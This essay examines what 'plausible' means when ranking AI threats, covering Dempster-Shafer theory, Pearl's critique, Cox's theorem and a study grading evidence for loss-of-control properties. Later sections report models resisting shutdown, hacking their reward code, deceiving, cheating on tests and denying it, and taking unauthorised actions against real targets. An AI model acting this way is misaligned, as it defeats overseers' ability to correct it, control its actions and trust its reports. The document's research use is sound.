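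Shackle's method considers the size of possible gains and losses as well as how surprising they would be. For each option, the decision-maker picks out the one gain and the one loss that most hold her attention, given how large and how plausible they are. She then compares the options by these pairs of "focus outcomes" and ignores all other outcomes.

Derbyshire and colleagues use "surprise" differently, to mean contrast with past experience and present knowledge, which is almost the opposite of fit with existing beliefs. Subcontracting could be fairly surprising in their sense simply because nobody has seen it, even if nothing would prevent it.

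### Likelihood and the knowledge behind it

Risk analysts have tried to make the word more precise. In *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context*, Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage (2022) reviewed its definitions and concluded that plausibility combines how likely an event is with how good the knowledge behind that judgment is. They recommend expressing the likelihood as an imprecise probability, a range used where the evidence does not support a single number, and giving a separate judgment of the strength of the knowledge.

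The team might say, for instance, that subcontracting has a 0.1% to 20% chance of causing serious harm within ten years, based on weak knowledge. It might give the pathogen 2% to 10%, based on moderately strong knowledge. Many people use the word "plausible" to avoid this kind of precision. Glette-Iversen (2024) acknowledges this in *Contributions to Risk Analysis*, a doctoral thesis that includes the 2022 paper, but argues that prudent use of the word requires some precision about both likelihood and knowledge.

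Stating both is more informative, but it doesn't rank the two threats, because subcontracting has the higher upper limit and the pathogen has the higher lower limit. It is also unclear which way weak knowledge should count. If "plausible" means "well supported", weak knowledge makes a threat less plausible. But Derbyshire and colleagues, who include Aven, warn against dismissing an extreme outcome because of a low probability that rests on weak knowledge. On that view, weak knowledge is a reason to keep a threat on the list. Once the team has stated a range and described its knowledge, calling the threat "plausible" adds no information.

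Two other senses of "plausible" are common enough to matter here. In Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical way of combining evidence, the Plausibility of a claim is one minus the weight of evidence against it. Lohn recommends reporting this value. Some risk researchers instead grade the plausibility of a threat by the quality of the studies that support it.

| What "plausible" means | What makes a threat more plausible | Is subcontracting plausible? |
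|---|---|---|
| Enough evidence that it could occur (Wiek and colleagues) | Tests, cases or other evidence that it is possible | Not yet, unless a clear mechanism counts as evidence |
| Fit with existing beliefs (Connell and Keane) | Familiar causes, a short explanation, little conjecture | Yes, for most audiences |
| Little surprise (Shackle) | Fewer known obstacles | Yes |
| Likelihood and strength of knowledge (Glette-Iversen and colleagues) | Higher likelihood; the effect of weak knowledge is open to dispute | No single answer: wide range, weak knowledge |
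| Dempster-Shafer Plausibility | Less evidence against it | Yes, close to the maximum |
| Quality of supporting studies | More and better studies | No |

### A limit on scenarios and a spur to imagination

All six senses treat plausibility as a test for a finished scenario. Urueña López calls this its limiting role and distinguishes it from an enabling role, in which thinking about plausibility helps people anticipate what might happen. The team could ask what would have to be true for subcontracting to work. Some company would have to accept orders from an agent without checking who was behind them, and the contract would have to stay in force after the agent was shut down. Identifying these conditions might lead the team to a useful safeguard, such as a rule that an agent's contracts end when its operators switch it off, even if the team never decided how plausible the threat was.

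The two roles can conflict because a group that rejects implausible ideas early has fewer left to explore. Exploring every idea avoids this, but the group still needs some way to choose among them.

Imagining future worlds also makes the test harder to apply. In *(Im)Plausibility2*, Nordmann points out that a scenario requires judging both whether the imagined world is a plausible successor to the present one and whether an event is plausible within it. Subcontracting may seem very plausible in a world where agents trade freely, but the team also has to judge whether that world will come about. If the two judgments are probabilities, the team can multiply them. A 30% chance of such a world and a 10% chance of subcontracting within it give a 3% chance of both. Most of the senses of "plausible" have no comparable rule, and someone absorbed in a story may judge only whether the event is plausible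 within the imagined world.

### How plausibility turns back into probability

People can also use the word "plausible" but define it as a probability. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) wanted to help policymakers choose among policies against harms from AI in the news media, such as political manipulation. They began with short stories about these harms, set in the United States in 2029. An AI model rewrote each story as if certain policies were in force, then scored the results from 1 to 5 for severity, number of people affected, and plausibility.

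Their instructions to the model define plausibility as "likelihood by the described time horizon", which is a probability judgment on a five-point scale. But the model must also judge whether the story is coherent and whether its mechanism leads to the harm, which is closer to Connell and Keane's sense. The instructions also reserve a score of 5 for harms "already observed at scale", a criterion based on evidence, so a harm that was almost certain to appear for the first time in 2029 could not score a 5.

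Barnett and colleagues also instruct the model to give a 3 when plausibility is "truly indeterminate". They discard a case only if it scores below 3, so a threat like subcontracting would probably pass because so little is known about it. The test removed less than 0.1% of cases. Plausibility had no further effect on the results, because the formula for comparing policies includes how much each policy reduces a harm's severity and scale, but not how likely the harm was. A policy would get the same credit for reducing a harm that scored 3 for plausibility as for equally reducing one that scored 5.

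Barnett and colleagues designed the scoring to imitate members of the public, who had rated stories on a scale from "not plausible" to "extremely plausible". Six or seven people rated each of 234 stories. Their agreement, averaged across severity, scale and plausibility, was 0.07, where 1 would be perfect. Barnett and colleagues attributed the low agreement to the ratings being subjective. Different ideas of what "plausible" means may have contributed, but they cannot explain why people also disagreed about severity and scale.

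### The same evidence in opposite orders

Suppose two analysts, Maya and Tom, are comparing subcontracting with the pathogen. They have read the same studies and agree that AI models can help with several steps in making a pathogen, but that serious obstacles remain, such as the need for laboratory skills that few people have. They also agree that subcontracting has a clear mechanism, no known cases and almost no research.

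Maya asks which threat has more evidence that it could occur, and ranks the pathogen first. Tom asks which would surprise him less. He knows of several obstacles to the pathogen but none to subcontracting, so he ranks subcontracting first. Another study confirming the laboratory obstacles would not bring their rankings closer, because neither doubts those obstacles. If they report only which threat is "more plausible", their colleagues will wrongly assume that they disagree about AI.

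## Plausibility as the absence of contrary evidence

Maya and Tom could end their confusion by agreeing on a mathematical definition of "plausible". The best-known one comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statistician Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer developed in a 1976 book. The theory defines a claim's Plausibility as one minus the weight of evidence against it, and its Belief as the weight of evidence for it. In a May 2026 brief, Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes that policymakers keep asking experts how probable a catastrophe is, but also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

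### A die with three hidden faces

Lohn introduces the measures with a six-sided die. A player has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three. Only one face certainly has a star, so her Belief that she will roll a star is 1/6. Two faces certainly have none, which leaves four that could, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If she assumes that the hidden faces resemble the ones she has seen, the probability of a star is 1/3.

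The numbers differ because Dempster-Shafer theory lets her give weight to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. She puts 1/6 on "star", 2/6 on "blank" and 3/6 on "star or blank". Belief in a star is the weight on "star" alone, and Plausibility also includes the weight on "star or blank". To get a probability, she has to divide that 3/6 between "star" and "blank". Once she has seen every face, no weight is left on "star or blank", so all three numbers are the same.

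Lohn writes an expert's view of AI risk as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief in catastrophe is C, and the Plausibility of catastrophe is C + I, which equals 1 − N. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

### Two meanings of 25%

Lohn points out that experts with very different states of knowledge could all give the 25% chance of AI catastrophe that the Forecasting Research Institute's concerned group gave. An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] thinks she knows everything relevant and that the outcome still depends partly on chance. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has almost no evidence either way. Lohn calculates probability as C/(C + N), which gives 0.25 for both, but the Plausibility of catastrophe is 0.25 for the first expert and 0.997 for the second.

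Triplets could also show what a disagreement is about. The skeptics, whose median estimate was 0.001, might have had a triplet of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have the same Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Nobody asked them for triplets, and Lohn suspects that their Beliefs did differ, because the concerned group was impressed by cases where a more intelligent species had wiped out a less intelligent one. Still, triplets could help someone trying to resolve the dispute decide whether to look for evidence of danger or evidence of safety.

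### From a triplet back to a probability

Using the formula C/(C + N), which ignores I, means assuming that any missing evidence would divide in the same proportion as the evidence so far. The triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] is like a die with 1,000 faces, of which the player has seen one star and three blanks. Estimating from these four faces that 25% of all the faces are stars is reasonable if she saw them at random. Evidence about AI is not a random sample, since researchers choose what to study, often because they expect to find a problem.

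One could instead split the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe. The same triplet then gives a probability of 0.001 + 0.498, or about 0.5.

| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability as C/(C + N) | Probability with ignorance split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 | 0.499 |
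| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |
| The die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

Lohn's formula fails badly on the triplet [0.25, 0, 0.75]. This triplet describes an expert with some evidence for catastrophe, none against it, and a great deal of ignorance, yet the formula gives catastrophe a probability of 100%. It would do the same if her evidence for catastrophe were only 0.001. The formula also contradicts one of Lohn's own examples, in which a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Lohn says the probability of Mustard's guilt is above 80% but that nothing determines how far above. The witness's triplet is [0.8, 0, 0.2], so the formula would put that probability at 100%.

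A third method comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a long-standing critic of the theory. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, treats such evidence as a reason to revise a probability that someone already holds. For a yes-or-no question, the person multiplies their odds of catastrophe by the Plausibility of catastrophe divided by the Plausibility of no catastrophe. For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], this ratio is 0.997/0.999, or almost exactly 1, so a starting probability of 1% or 40% barely changes. This seems the most sensible way to read a triplet that contains hardly any evidence, but it requires a starting probability, which people who turn to Plausibility usually hope to avoid.

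### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert is 15% confident of catastrophe and another is 20% confident. Their combined view depends heavily on what they think about the remaining 85% and 80%.

The two experts may not know. Their triplets are then [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8], and each expert resembles a partly reliable witness. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992), Shafer imagines a witness telling him that a tree has fallen on his car. Such witnesses have been reliable 90% of the time, so his Belief in the fallen tree is 0.9. The other 10% is not evidence that his car is fine, because an unreliable witness can still be right. Similarly, the experts' evidence fails to establish a catastrophe only if both are unreliable, which has a chance of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. Their combined Belief is therefore 0.32, higher than either had alone. The Plausibility is 1, because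 neither has offered evidence against catastrophe.

Alternatively, each expert may assign all the weight they don't give to catastrophe to no catastrophe. Their triplets are then [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying the weights gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe. In the other two combinations the experts contradict each other, and those weights add up to 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29.

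Dempster's rule discards the contradictory part and scales up the rest. Dividing 0.03 and 0.68 by their sum, 0.71, gives a Belief in catastrophe of 0.042 and a Belief in its opposite of 0.958. Bayes's theorem gives the same answer if the prior probability of catastrophe is 50% and the experts' evidence is independent. Yager's rule instead counts contradiction as ignorance, so the combined triplet is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Lohn suggests that Yager's rule may be more appropriate when experts conflict because each has only partial information.

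Two experts' estimates of "15%" and "20%" can thus give a combined Belief of 0.32, 0.042 or 0.03. Most of this spread comes from uncertainty about what the experts meant, which an analyst could reduce by asking them. In this example, the choice of rule changes Belief only a little but changes Plausibility a lot. With the same triplets, the Plausibility of catastrophe is 0.042 under Dempster's rule and 0.32 under Yager's.

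Both rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent, which is doubtful for AI experts who read the same papers and argue with each other. For shared evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which is closer to taking an average. It gives a combined figure of about 0.17 for the experts who are certain about the remainder. Even the high Belief of 0.32 would raise a starting probability of 1% to only about 1.5% under Pearl's method.

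Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming, and cites the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh on the paradoxes that can result. In a case like Zadeh's, two experts predict which of the research team's threats will cause the first disaster. One gives 99% to the pathogen, the other gives 99% to the sabotage, and both give the remaining 1% to the slow loss of control. Dempster's rule discards everything the experts disagree on, so it makes the slow loss of control certain even though both consider it very unlikely. Yager's rule gives it a Belief of 0.0001 and counts the rest as ignorance, which seems much closer to the truth. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) keeps Shafer's basic idea but abandons Dempster's rule.

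### Pearl's criticism

To support the proposal, Lohn quotes Pearl's remark, from the summary of his 1990 paper, that Belief and Plausibility offer a rich language for describing evidence. But in the next sentence, Pearl says that the methods for turning this evidence into a basis for decisions cannot use that richness, and that simpler methods compete with them.

Pearl's main objection is that Belief is the probability that the evidence *proves* a claim, whereas someone making a decision usually needs the probability that the claim is *true*. For example, an engineer repairing a circuit wants to know how likely it is that a part has failed. The probability that the part *must* have failed, because nothing else could explain the fault, may be much lower.

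Acting directly on Belief can lead to poor decisions. In one example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter tosses a coin to guess which, saying ham for heads and turkey for tails. Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right, so he has a 50% chance of winning whichever sandwich it is. Yet his Belief that he will win is 0, because while the sandwich is unknown, neither heads nor tails would prove Peter right. If Paul learns which sandwich it is, one of the two outcomes would prove Peter right, so his Belief rises to 0.5 whether it is ham or turkey. Someone who acted directly on Belief might therefore pay to find out what was in the sandwich, although the answer could not affect the chance of winning.

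Shafer replied that Pearl was relying on the principle that if a person's confidence would rise to the same level whatever she learned, it should already be at that level. Shafer thinks this principle does not hold for reasoning in general and is persuasive only within probability theory, and only when a person knows she will learn one of two specific things. That defence is weak for a research team commissioning a test, since the team often knows that the test will either find the dangerous behaviour or not.

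Pearl also denies that the gap between Belief and Plausibility reliably measures ignorance. Suppose one of three prisoners, Art, Bob and Carl, will be executed, and each has a one in three chance. A guard who knows which one tells Art that Carl will go free. The guard would never tell Art his own fate, and Art doesn't know how the guard chooses between naming Bob and naming Carl when both will go free. Depending on how the guard chooses, the probability that Art will die could be anything from 0 to 1/2. But Dempster's rule sets both Belief and Plausibility at 1/2. The gap is now zero, which suggests that Art has all the information he needs, though he still doesn't know how the guard chooses.

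The theory also has trouble with "if" statements, which are common in threat models. Suppose the team judges that an AI agent's sabotage would succeed with certainty 0.9 if people monitor the agent, and 0.7 if another AI system does. One or the other will be monitoring, so the team should be at least 0.7 certain of success. But the usual way of encoding these rules gives a Belief of 0.63, because if the team doesn't know who is monitoring, it can prove success only when both rules hold, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.7.

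In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl reports that all the discussants acknowledged problems with using belief functions to guide decisions. One of them, Philippe Smets, recommended converting Beliefs into ordinary probabilities before acting. Pearl asks whether it is worth carrying the extra detail that far only to discard it.

Pearl does think the theory describes how people talk. Someone who says "I think it's true, but I'm only 20% sure" expects listeners to become more confident, even though a 20% probability would make the claim unlikely. This supports Lohn's suggestion that some experts who state a high probability of catastrophe are reporting Belief instead. Lohn says people might report Belief and Plausibility less accurately than probabilities, which forecasters have practised more, or more accurately, if judging an expert's reliability is easier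 than judging whether the expert is right. Lohn mainly aims to help people think and communicate about risk, rather than to measure it more accurately.

### Cox's theorem

The physicist Richard Cox gave a more general reason to doubt that plausibility can replace probability. In 1946 he asked what rules any sensible measure of plausibility would have to follow. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, sets out the conditions. In simplified form, the main ones are:

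- The plausibility of a claim, given some information, is a single number.
- The plausibility that a claim is false depends only on the plausibility that it is true.
- The plausibility that two claims are both true depends only on how plausible one of them is, and how plausible the other would be if that one were true.

By Cox's theorem, such a measure is probability on a different scale if it also meets some technical conditions. If a team rated threats from 0 to 10 without mentioning probability, and its ratings met all the conditions, a suitable rescaling would turn them into probabilities. Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, applies this to courts, where some legal theorists hold that juries compare the plausibility of the prosecution's and the defence's explanations instead of calculating probabilities. Lazic argues that if these comparisons are coherent, "twice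 as plausible" means that one explanation is twice as probable as the other, given the evidence.

Belief and Plausibility avoid this conclusion because they are a pair of numbers. Belief alone violates the condition about false claims. The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.25, 0, 0.75] have the same Belief in catastrophe, but the Belief that there will be no catastrophe is 0.75 in the first and 0 in the second. The theory's advocates consider this an advantage because it lets them distinguish doubt from ignorance. But Van Horn points out that some claims can no longer be ranked against each other, and that a decision-maker loses the simple rule of choosing the action with the highest expected value.

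The theorem can also fail to apply to a single-number measure. *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (Halpern, 1999) gives an example in a world with only 12 possible states. The measure meets Cox's main conditions, and smoothness conditions stronger than Cox's, but no rescaling turns it into a probability. Cox's proof requires that when someone combines three claims, the order makes no difference, whatever plausibilities the claims have. In a finite world, only some plausibilities occur, and the main conditions do not guarantee that the order is irrelevant for the rest.

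Assuming that plausibilities come in arbitrarily fine gradations can repair the theorem. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, finds this assumption unnatural and notes that it excludes any scale with a limited number of grades. A team that sorts threats into "low", "medium" and "high" plausibility can therefore reject the theorem without being inconsistent.

That exemption covers fewer cases than it seems to. The assumption becomes easier to accept if the team will compare its threats with coin tosses or lottery draws, as Savage's method required. Van Horn adds that a general system of reasoning should be able to handle any problem, even one with very fine gradations. Halpern suspects that the exceptions are all close to probabilities in some sense, and does not recommend abandoning probability, which has other justifications.

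The conditions also exclude the rule, which people often use, of judging a chain of events by its weakest link. Under this rule, a threat model with five steps, each with a plausibility of 0.8, would itself have a plausibility of 0.8. If these were probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it, the whole chain would have a probability of only 0.33. The weakest-link rule satisfies the three conditions listed above but fails a technical one, that making any step more plausible should make the whole chain more plausible. That condition seems right for threat models, since a safeguard that makes one step less likely is useful even if another step was already the weakest.

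### Ranking the unknown first

Suppose the team gives the pathogen a triplet of [0.3, 0.4, 0.3], because studies point both ways, and gives subcontracting [0, 0.01, 0.99], because there are almost no studies. Subcontracting then ranks first by Plausibility (0.99 to 0.6), but the pathogen ranks first by Belief (0.3 to 0). This is roughly the disagreement between Tom and Maya, and the theory does not determine which of them to follow.

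Ranking by Plausibility puts the least-studied threats at the top. A threat that nobody has investigated has a Plausibility of 1, the same as a threat that researchers have proved beyond doubt. Lohn expects ignorance about AI to produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" that may lead to more aggressive policy. But the same ignorance also makes safety look plausible. With the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the Plausibility of catastrophe is 0.997 and the Plausibility of no catastrophe is 0.999.

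Weighting effort by Plausibility would be worse, because anyone could attract more money to an unstudied threat by dividing it into ten variants, each with a Plausibility of 1. Weighting by Belief would give unstudied threats nothing. Decision rules that use lower and upper bounds on probability can avoid both extremes, but Belief and Plausibility are not always such bounds, as the three prisoners problem shows.

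Plausibility works best for screening. In *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions*, an email to other researchers, Pearl (1999) describes a school timetable in which one teacher has an 80% chance of being unable to work on Mondays and Thursdays. A colleague may reasonably ask how likely it is that she *could* teach mathematics (Plausibility) or that she will be *forced* to teach on Tuesday evening (Belief). Screening a threat similarly means checking whether anything rules it out. A team that removed a threat only when its Plausibility was very low would need evidence against it. NASA's managers had no such evidence when they dismissed commercial spaceflight as unrealistic. However, every unstudied threat would pass this test, so it will do little to shorten the list.

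Lohn's two extra questions can still help the team decide what to do with the threats that remain. If its members report almost no evidence for or against subcontracting, funding a small study may be better than funding a full project or nothing. The team could give an agent a budget, tell it that a shutdown is coming, and see whether it tries to hire a replacement.

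## Plausibility as the quality of the evidence

Testing whether an AI agent hires a replacement before a shutdown would teach the team something about subcontracting, but how much would depend on the quality of the test. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of plausibility on the quality of such tests. Glette-Iversen and colleagues had combined an event's likelihood with the strength of the knowledge behind it. Uuk and colleagues leave likelihood out because few studies of dangerous AI capabilities discuss probabilities and exact figures would be hard to defend. They grade only the quality of the evidence and whether it points towards the danger or away from it.

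Their subject is loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. They consider only systems that resist human oversight and seek power without anyone intending it, which excludes the team's third threat, a gradual handover of decisions to AI. They used published threat models to identify eight properties such a system would need, then asked how well the evidence supports the claim that current or near-future AI has each one. They focus more on AI systems' capabilities than on their tendencies, because there is less research on tendencies.

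### How the scoring works

The 19 studies they chose tested AI models released up to mid-2025. They favoured studies that had influenced the debate about AI safety, and concede that this probably over-represents striking positive results. Several studies bear on more than one property, which makes 25 pairs of a study and a property. For each pair, three of the authors separately judged three kinds of validity:

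- *Construct validity* is whether the study measures the property it claims to measure. A model that seems to know it is in a test might only remember the questions from its training data.
- *Content validity* is whether the study covers the whole property or only a narrow part of it.
- *External validity* is whether the result would hold outside the experiment, with other models and in realistic conditions.

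They scored each kind as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided. The three scores then determine a verdict on the study:

| Scores | Study found evidence for the property | Study found evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| At least two reasonable, none insufficient | Highly plausible | Highly implausible |
| At least two cautionary, none insufficient | Weakly plausible | Weakly implausible |
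| Any insufficient | Speculative | Speculative |

A second set of rules combines the studies of each property into one grade. A property is highly plausible if at least one study has that grade and no study graded "weakly" or "highly" points the other way. It is weakly plausible if the best evidence available is weakly plausible and most of the evidence points in that direction. The same rules apply in reverse for "implausible". A property is speculative if all its studies are speculative, or if studies of the same grade contradict each other in roughly equal numbers.

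### Situational awareness, step by step

Situational awareness is a model's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances, including whether someone is testing it. Six of the studies are relevant to it. In one by Phuong and colleagues, models failed tasks that required it. That study's construct and content validity were scored as reasonable and its external validity as "caution", so its verdict is "highly implausible". Studies by Binder and colleagues and by Laine and colleagues scored "caution" on every type of validity. Uuk and colleagues count both as evidence against the property, so each study's verdict is "weakly implausible".

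The other three studies found evidence for it. Two scored "caution" throughout and are weakly plausible. One reported that a model behaved differently when it thought nobody was monitoring it, and the other that models could describe behaviours they had learned in training. Needham and colleagues reported that models often know when someone is evaluating them. All three raters scored that study's construct validity as insufficient because the models might have recognised public test questions, so the study is speculative.

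The two weakly plausible studies rule out a verdict of "highly implausible" for the property as a whole. Uuk and colleagues settle on "weakly implausible" because three studies point against the property and only two usable ones point towards it. Their written rules don't clearly support that verdict. With two weakly plausible studies and two weakly implausible ones, the rules would make the property "speculative" unless the study by Phuong and colleagues breaks the tie. Both of that study's "reasonable" scores were two-to-one votes, so it would have lost the higher grade if one vote had changed.

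The direction of the evidence is debatable too. Uuk and colleagues count Binder and colleagues' paper as negative because the ability did not generalise well, even though its subtitle is "Language models can learn about themselves by introspection". They count Laine and colleagues' study as negative because scores rose with general ability, which raises doubts about whether the test measured situational awareness. That is a good reason to rate the study's construct validity lower, but it is hardly evidence that models lack situational awareness.

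### Six properties with the same grade

The table lists the verdict on each property and the verdicts Uuk and colleagues think a stricter or more generous rater would have reached.

| Property | Meaning | Studies for and against | Verdict | Strict scoring | Generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Pursuing goals and carrying out plans independently | 3–0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
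| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 1–1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization | Learning an unwanted goal that happened to work in training | 1–0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2–0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how training rewards a model | 2–0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
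| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2–0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 3–3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to achieve something | 6–1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Some striking results are graded only "weakly plausible". Denison and colleagues trained models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to exploit. Some of the models then rewrote the code that set their rewards, which nobody had trained them to do. They did so less than 1% of the time, but further training against such behaviour did not eliminate it. The grade is low mainly because ordinary training may never produce these conditions. Lynch and colleagues found that models resisted shutdown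 in staged crises, but a harmful action was the only way for the model to preserve its goal, so the models may have been solving the problem they were given rather than trying to survive.

Uuk and colleagues also call loss of control "weakly plausible". They stress that this label means the evidence has serious limitations, not that the danger is unlikely, and that it is not a probability. Even as a summary of evidence, the label is odd, because it matches the strongest grade that any of the eight properties reached. The threat models treat all eight as necessary for loss of control. If they are, loss of control can't be more plausible than the least plausible property, situational awareness, which is graded "weakly implausible". Uuk and colleagues reply that they are only summarising the evidence, since nobody has a validated model of how the properties combine.

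### Choosing between threats with these grades

A six-way tie would be little help to a team that wanted to rank the eight properties, and the sensitivity analysis does not break it. Six properties tie at "speculative" under strict scoring, and six tie at "weakly plausible" under generous scoring. Strategic deception comes first or joint first in every version, but it also has seven studies, more than any other property, so its lead may partly reflect how much researchers have studied it.

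The ties arise because 63 of the 75 final scores were "caution", the middle score. Another 8 were "reasonable" and 4 were "insufficient". For external validity, 24 of 25 were "caution", so that part of the scale distinguishes almost nothing. All three raters agreed on 60% of the scores, and two of the three agreed on nearly all the rest. A standard measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, gives only 0.24, but it is misleadingly low when one answer is so common. A measure designed for such cases gives 0.67. The judgments were not fully independent, though, because all three raters had access to the same AI-generated lists of possible flaws in the studies.

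A single "insufficient" score can also discard a lot of information. Weij and colleagues found that models can deliberately underperform on tests, but because the study's construct validity was scored insufficient, it gets the same "speculative" grade as a study that found nothing. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge this and sensibly advise readers to note the direction of speculative findings as well, but readers who do so are no longer relying on the grade.

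One rater's vote could have changed the rating for autonomous replication without any new evidence about AI. Pan and colleagues found evidence for autonomous replication, and Black and colleagues found evidence against it. One of the three raters scored the content validity of both studies as insufficient. If a second rater had agreed about the negative study, that study would have counted as speculative, and the rating would have risen to "weakly plausible". If a second rater had instead agreed about the positive study, the rating would have fallen to "weakly implausible".

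The grades also apply to properties, but the team has to choose between threats. An agent that sabotages safety research probably needs agency and strategic deception, but it may not need to copy itself. To judge the risk of sabotage from the grades, the team would have to decide which properties sabotage requires and how likely they are to occur together. Uuk and colleagues warn that the properties may reinforce each other, so studying them separately could understate or overstate the danger.

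They say that decisions should depend on how severe a harm would be and what safeguards are available, as well as on how plausible the harm is. They also treat weak evidence as a reason to look for better evidence, in keeping with the precautionary principle. But they advise regulators not to divert limited resources from risks with "stronger evidentiary foundations". A regulator who followed that advice literally would allocate effort partly by the quality of the evidence. The budget for a well-studied danger would then be protected even if a poorly studied one had a larger expected loss and more room for improvement.

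### Dangers that nobody can test realistically

The most realistic test of autonomous replication would be to let a model try to copy itself onto computers that its developers don't control, but no responsible researcher would run that test. Uuk and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to achieve high external validity for the most dangerous properties, however capable the models become.

Under their rules, a study with cautionary external validity can still reach "highly plausible" if its construct and content validity are both reasonable. But safety limits can lower content validity too, because researchers may only be able to test separate steps of a dangerous process. If the test is too unlike real use, its external validity becomes insufficient and the study is graded speculative, whatever its results. A low grade may therefore mean that the property is rare, or only that nobody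 can study it safely.

Uuk and colleagues reply that regulators should expect different levels of evidence for different kinds of risk. This is fair, but it means that the same grade means different things for different threats. Researchers can measure how much an AI model helps people with many of the separate steps in making a pathogen. If "weakly plausible" is nearly the highest grade that an agent's sabotage could receive, the team can't conclude much from the pathogen's higher grade.

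Models that recognise tests make the problem worse. Under the scoring rules, a study's external validity is insufficient if its results probably come from models recognising the test. As models get better at this, more studies of deception and self-preservation could be graded speculative even as the danger grows.

### Evidence from late 2026

The study came out in October 2026, when the newest models it covered were more than a year old. Uuk and colleagues describe their verdicts as a baseline for monitoring, not an upper limit on the risk. Their verdict on situational awareness is the most outdated.

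*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes tests of new models before their release. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), finds that many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In 96% of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

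Some of this suspicion seems to affect what models do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal states during its audits. In 43% of transcripts, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. However, cheema argues that Anthropic has not shown how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

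A model that often suspects it is being tested may still be bad at recognising a test. In July 2026, the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The newer evidence is therefore much stronger for one part of situational awareness, suspecting a test, than for another, being right about it, and a single grade for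 the whole property hides that difference.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is hard to reconcile with a rule that can class a study as speculative because the model recognised the test. A model can also mistake a real setting for a simulated one, as Mythos 5 did with its targets.

In newer tests, the institute checked five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The false denials may not have been strategic, but because all five models cheated, reward hacking looks less like a product of the unusual training Denison and colleagues used.

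Companies have also begun to publish cases of their agents misbehaving. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour over the previous six months. Gibson (2026) writes in *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* that the best-known recent case is one in which an OpenAI agent, on its own initiative, hacked a system at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

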